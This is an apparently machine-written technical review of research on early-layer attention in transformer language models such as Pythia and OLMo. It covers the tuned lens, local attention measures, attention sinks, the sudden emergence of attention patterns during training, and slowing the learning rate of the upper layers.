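The case studies in the Pythia paper cover gender bias, memorisation and the effect of how often a fact appears in the training text. EleutherAI does not seem to have claimed in 2023, in these or similar words, that early attention is non-referential. EleutherAI's *Interpreting Across Time* describes the general aim of learning how a model's behaviour changes during training, but makes no claim about attention patterns.

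EleutherAI also published a blog post that compares individual heads in GPT-2 small before and after additional training to write negative film reviews. That training changed only the last two layers, so the post gives no evidence about early heads. Most of what we know about early attention in Pythia comes from researchers outside EleutherAI.

### The tuned lens

EleutherAI's other relevant work from 2023 is the tuned lens, a method for estimating what a model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, developed it from an older method, the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step directly to the residual stream in the middle of the model. This often gives nonsense, because different layers represent the same information differently. The tuned lens translates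 the vector first:

prediction(x) = softmax[LayerNorm(xA + b) U]

Here x is the residual stream at one position after the chosen layer, and U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into predictions. Researchers train the lens's matrix A and vector b separately for each layer, without changing the model, so that the result is as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

Belrose and colleagues removed directions from the residual stream at layer 18 of Pythia 410M to check that the lens relies on information the model uses. The directions that had the most influence on the lens also tended to have the most influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

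They also found that answers Pythia 12B took longer to learn tended to need more layers. For each question in a set of multiple-choice tests, they recorded when in training the model settled on its answer, and after how many layers the finished model's provisional answer stopped changing. The correlation between the two was positive on all 11 tests they reported, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66.

The lens shows what a model has computed by a given layer, but not which tokens the heads attended to. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 4, 2 and 0. Its output is 2 whether it puts all its weight on the second token or half on the first and half on the third, so the lens receives the same number in both cases.

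The feedforward block adds to the same total, so a change in the provisional prediction may not come from attention. The lens can also miss information that heads carry, because it is trained only to match the next-token prediction, while early heads often write information for later layers.

### Attention to the last five tokens

A more direct approach is to measure how far back heads attend. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose that language models work in four overlapping stages, starting with detokenization. If so, early heads should attend more to nearby tokens than later heads do. They measured the share of attention on the previous five tokens in GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, and found it was higher in the early layers.

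They also deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models mostly kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. The main exception was deleting or swapping the first layer, which left the models almost unable to predict the next token.

This is weak evidence about first-layer attention, because deleting the first layer also removes its feedforward block. In Pythia, that block depends only on the current token, and Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Later layers would probably fail without the block even if the first-layer heads did nothing useful.

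Attention sinks complicate the five-token measure. Take two heads with these invented weights:

| | First token (sink) | Previous five tokens | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early head | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Later head | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The later head gives nearby tokens less than a third as much attention as the early head does. But if we leave out the sink, the later head gives them 0.12 of the remaining 0.20, or 60%, compared with 40% for the early head. The measured decline with depth could therefore come partly from sinks, which are more common after the first few layers of many models.

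Distance also doesn't show why a head attends to a nearby token. Lad and colleagues examined one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, comparing 16-token texts that end in a four-token word with texts that don't. At the end of a four-token word, the head attended most strongly to the word's first token, three places back. It didn't do this in the other texts, so its attention depends on content as well as distance. But the texts differ in several tokens, so the comparison doesn't show which of them the head responds to.

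### Cutting off the distant text

Without measuring attention, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether early layers specialise in nearby tokens. If these layers do, removing the distant text should barely change the vectors they produce. The team took texts from the Pile, cut each one down to its last five tokens, and compared the residual stream at the final token with the one from the full text. All positions share a large common component, so the team subtracted the average vector before computing the cosine similarity.

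The similarity was highest in the earliest layers, fell gradually over about the first ten layers, and then roughly levelled off. Even at the start it was below 1 because some information from further back was already present, which is why the team described the specialisation as soft. When they kept only the current token and a start marker, the similarity was much lower even after the first layer, so nearby tokens affect the residual stream from the beginning.

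The results also depended on the kind of token. After one layer, and with ten tokens of context, the similarity was extremely high for most words and word fragments, lower for common words such as "the", and lower still for punctuation. The team guessed that a model has to join word fragments before it can do much else with them, but can start collecting distant information at a comma immediately. They also suggested that cutting the text may turn some punctuation marks into sinks.

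A reader objected that these curves show no specialisation by range. The curves for five and ten tokens of context fell almost together, which suggests that the same layers gather information from both distances. The ten-token curve also fell mostly in the early layers, so those layers also seem to gather most of the information from more than ten tokens back.

The same curve can support both readings. Suppose, as a made-up example, that with ten tokens of context the similarity is 0.95 after the first layer, 0.85 after the fourth, 0.76 after the eighth and 0.75 after the sixteenth. It is highest at the start, as the team predicted. But it falls by 0.19 between the first and eighth layers and by only 0.01 over the next eight, so nearly all the distant information has arrived by the eighth layer.

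One of the post's authors replied that five and ten tokens both count as short range, and that the claim was only that early layers attend less to tokens 100 places back. The reader answered that the team should then have tested longer contexts, and suggested measuring the attention distances of individual heads.

The objection seems right about the curves. The similarity after a layer reflects everything missing up to that layer, so a high value early on may only mean that few layers have acted yet. The test is good evidence that early layers use nearby tokens, but not that they use distant ones less than later layers do. In the direct measurements of GPT-2 small described earlier, the first layer has both local and broad heads, and attention distances are shortest in the third to fifth layers.

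### Sudden changes during training

Heads don't start training with these patterns. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when the patterns appear in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used five model sizes, with ten versions of each that differ in their random starting weights.

In one task, the model has to continue a repeated sequence by predicting "9" after "1 … 9 1 … 8". All ten versions of the two largest models learned this, but some versions of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In an individual run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

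To test whether attention caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint just before it and replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the checkpoint just after. They left the rest of the older model unchanged, including the matrices that produce the value vectors. They ranked all heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer, then replaced the patterns of up to 16 heads together. This recovered most of the improvement. Sixteen heads are a third of those in Pythia 70M but about 4% of those in Pythia 410M.

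Two of these heads had changed from nearly even attention to clear patterns, one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. The model needed both. Adding the right attention patterns was enough to make older value vectors useful, which is the reverse of the experiments with fixed weights. The older model could already carry much of the information it needed but didn't yet attend to the right places.

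This result covers heads at all depths, so it doesn't isolate the early layers. Baherwani and colleagues also excluded heads whose attention to the first token rose at every position, which included many of the most influential heads, especially at early checkpoints. The growth of sinks may therefore also have contributed to the new ability.

They then looked at why selective patterns take so long to learn, using a task where the right pattern is known. A one-layer transformer is given 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each new bit is 1 if the sum of three of the input bits is odd and 0 if it is even, so 1, 0 and 1 give 0. The three positions differ between output bits but are the same in every text, so the right pattern depends only on position.

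The model made no progress for long periods and then improved suddenly. At one such jump, two heads switched from attending nearly evenly to attending to the right positions for one output bit. When the researchers artificially raised the attention scores of the right positions, the model learned the whole task almost at once. Without this help, models given 32 input bits almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 training steps, unless each answer depended on a single bit or on all of them.

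Even a fixed, positional pattern can thus be hard for attention to learn. MLP-Mixer, a design that learns a fixed table of mixing weights instead of computing them from queries and keys, learned the task about ten times faster. It did worse than a transformer on another task, where the right pattern was the same small window around every position, probably because it had to learn the window separately for each position. Baherwani and colleagues caution that content-dependent patterns, such as those of induction heads, may develop differently.

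### Sinks and useful heads

The order in which heads develop could show whether useful attention grows out of sinks. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examines Pythia 1B and two models trained on a different collection of text, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token.

Xu ran ten checkpoints of each model on 256-token sequences that end by repeating an earlier token. For each head, Xu divided the attention on a target, such as the first token, by the average attention on other positions. Xu classed a head as a sink head if this ratio was at least 30 for the first token and higher than for any other kind of target. This test is lenient, because at the end of a 256-token text a head can reach a ratio of 30 by putting only about 11% of its attention on the first token.

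The table shows how many billion tokens each model had seen at the first of these checkpoints to reach each milestone:

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| Thirty heads that favour the previous token | 6 | 117 | 20 |
| Sinks in 10% of heads | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| Sinks in half of heads | 300 | 264 | 419 |

In OLMo and OLMoE, induction heads came well before most of the sinks, so useful attention can develop before most sinks form. The order in Pythia is less clear, because the previous checkpoint in this series, at 1.1 billion tokens, had neither induction heads nor sinks. In a separate check at 2.1 billion tokens, a head had an induction ratio of 125, far above Xu's threshold of 50. Counting the sinks at that checkpoint would help show which came first.

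Sinks in Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers of eight heads, also appeared in particular parts of the model:

| Tokens seen | Sink heads in layers 1–4 | Layer 5 | Layers 6–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 0 of 32 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 88 |
| 6.3 billion | 0 of 32 | 0 of 8 | 14 of 88 |
| 21 billion | 0 of 32 | 7 of 8 | 31 of 88 |
| 300 billion | 0 of 32 | 8 of 8 | 66 of 88 |

The first four layers of Pythia 1B, a quarter of the model, had no sink heads at any checkpoint. If early attention in this model is non-referential, a sink on the first token can't be the usual reason. The heads would have to follow position, spread their attention evenly, or carry nothing useful from the tokens they attend to. The sharp change at the fifth layer also strengthens the concern about the five-token measure, because sinks draw attention away from nearby tokens from that layer on.

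OLMo 1B also had no sink heads in its first two layers, but by the end of training, 14 of the 16 heads in the third layer and all 16 in the fourth were sink heads. Xu concludes that the absence of sinks from the first two layers is a property of the architecture. This is too strong a claim about transformers in general, because many first-layer heads in Llama 3.1 8B are sink heads when the text begins with a start marker, even by a stricter threshold. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* also found that sinks in Mistral-7B receive 60% of all attention, and that their share is highest in the early layers.

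Xu's explanation is also doubtful. It assumes that the second layer receives no mixture of tokens because the first layer has no sinks, but first-layer heads mix tokens whenever they attend to more than the current token. The two-layer process that creates sinks in Llama is a more direct explanation for models without a marker.

The same study found an induction head in OLMo 1B's third layer. Early layers can therefore contain induction heads, although GPT-2 small's don't. In Pythia 1B, the strongest induction head is in the fifth layer, and one of its previous-token heads is in the fourth.

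Xu also measured how varied a head's output is across texts. The measure is about 1 if the output always lies along the same direction and 10 if it varies equally along ten. For Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, the measure rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 billion and 0.54 billion tokens, long before the head had a recognisable induction pattern. So a head's output can start to vary with the text before the head attends selectively. Even a head that averages over all earlier tokens could produce varied output, since different texts have different averages.

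Heads can also change roles during training. In Pythia 1B and OLMoE, some heads that showed a strong induction pattern early in training later lost it. The ratios of the two strongest in OLMoE fell from about 160 to 3 or less. When Xu disabled groups of these heads, the ones that had become duplicate-token heads still mattered to the task, but the ones that had become sinks did not. No sink head stopped being a sink. A head that is non-referential in a finished model may therefore have selected tokens by content earlier in training.

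### When upper layers specialise too soon

Later heads rely on the early layers' output, so they can also learn their attention patterns too early in training. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-layer, 270-million-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens. In one version, they cut the query and key learning rate in the upper half of the model to a quarter of its normal value, then restored it once the lower half had begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token.

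This lowered the final perplexity from 26.8 to 26.3, averaged over three runs. The model also needed 13% fewer tokens to match the ordinary model's final loss. When Zhu and colleagues instead halved the learning rate for all parameters, perplexity rose to 31.4.

The way softmax learns suggests why an early mistake can last. If o is the weighted sum of a head's value vectors, a small change in the score of token j changes o at this rate:

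∂o/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(vⱼ − o)

The effect of raising a token's score is proportional to the weight aⱼ that the token already has. Suppose a head should attend to a token that currently gets 0.01 of its attention, because another token gets nearly all the rest. For the same difference between vⱼ and o, raising the token's score has a twenty-fifth of the effect it would have at a weight of 0.25. The training signal is therefore weak when a head confidently attends to the wrong token.

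Zhu and colleagues tested how much the upper half of each model depended on selective attention by setting its queries and keys to zero, which makes attention uniform. After 3% of training, this raised perplexity by 82 in the ordinary model and by 0.35 in the slowed one. At the end of training, the increases were 146 and 17. The slowed model predicted text better than the ordinary one while depending much less on selective attention in its upper half.

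The lower half developed at the same rate in both versions and met the researchers' standard for copying after 3% of training, so some selection by content seems to form there very early. But the standard was low, requiring that on average 0.5% of a head's attention at repeated tokens go to the most recent earlier copy. The lower half also covered ten layers, twice as many as the first quarter of the model.

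The benefit of slowing the upper half of the layers depends on the model's design. In a version built like Llama, it lowered perplexity by only 0.02. Most of the difference between designs came from Llama's gated feedforward blocks, which multiply two signals together and, early in training, write smaller vectors to the residual stream. Pythia's feedforward blocks have no such gate, so its upper layers may also specialise too soon, but Zhu and colleagues did not test Pythia.
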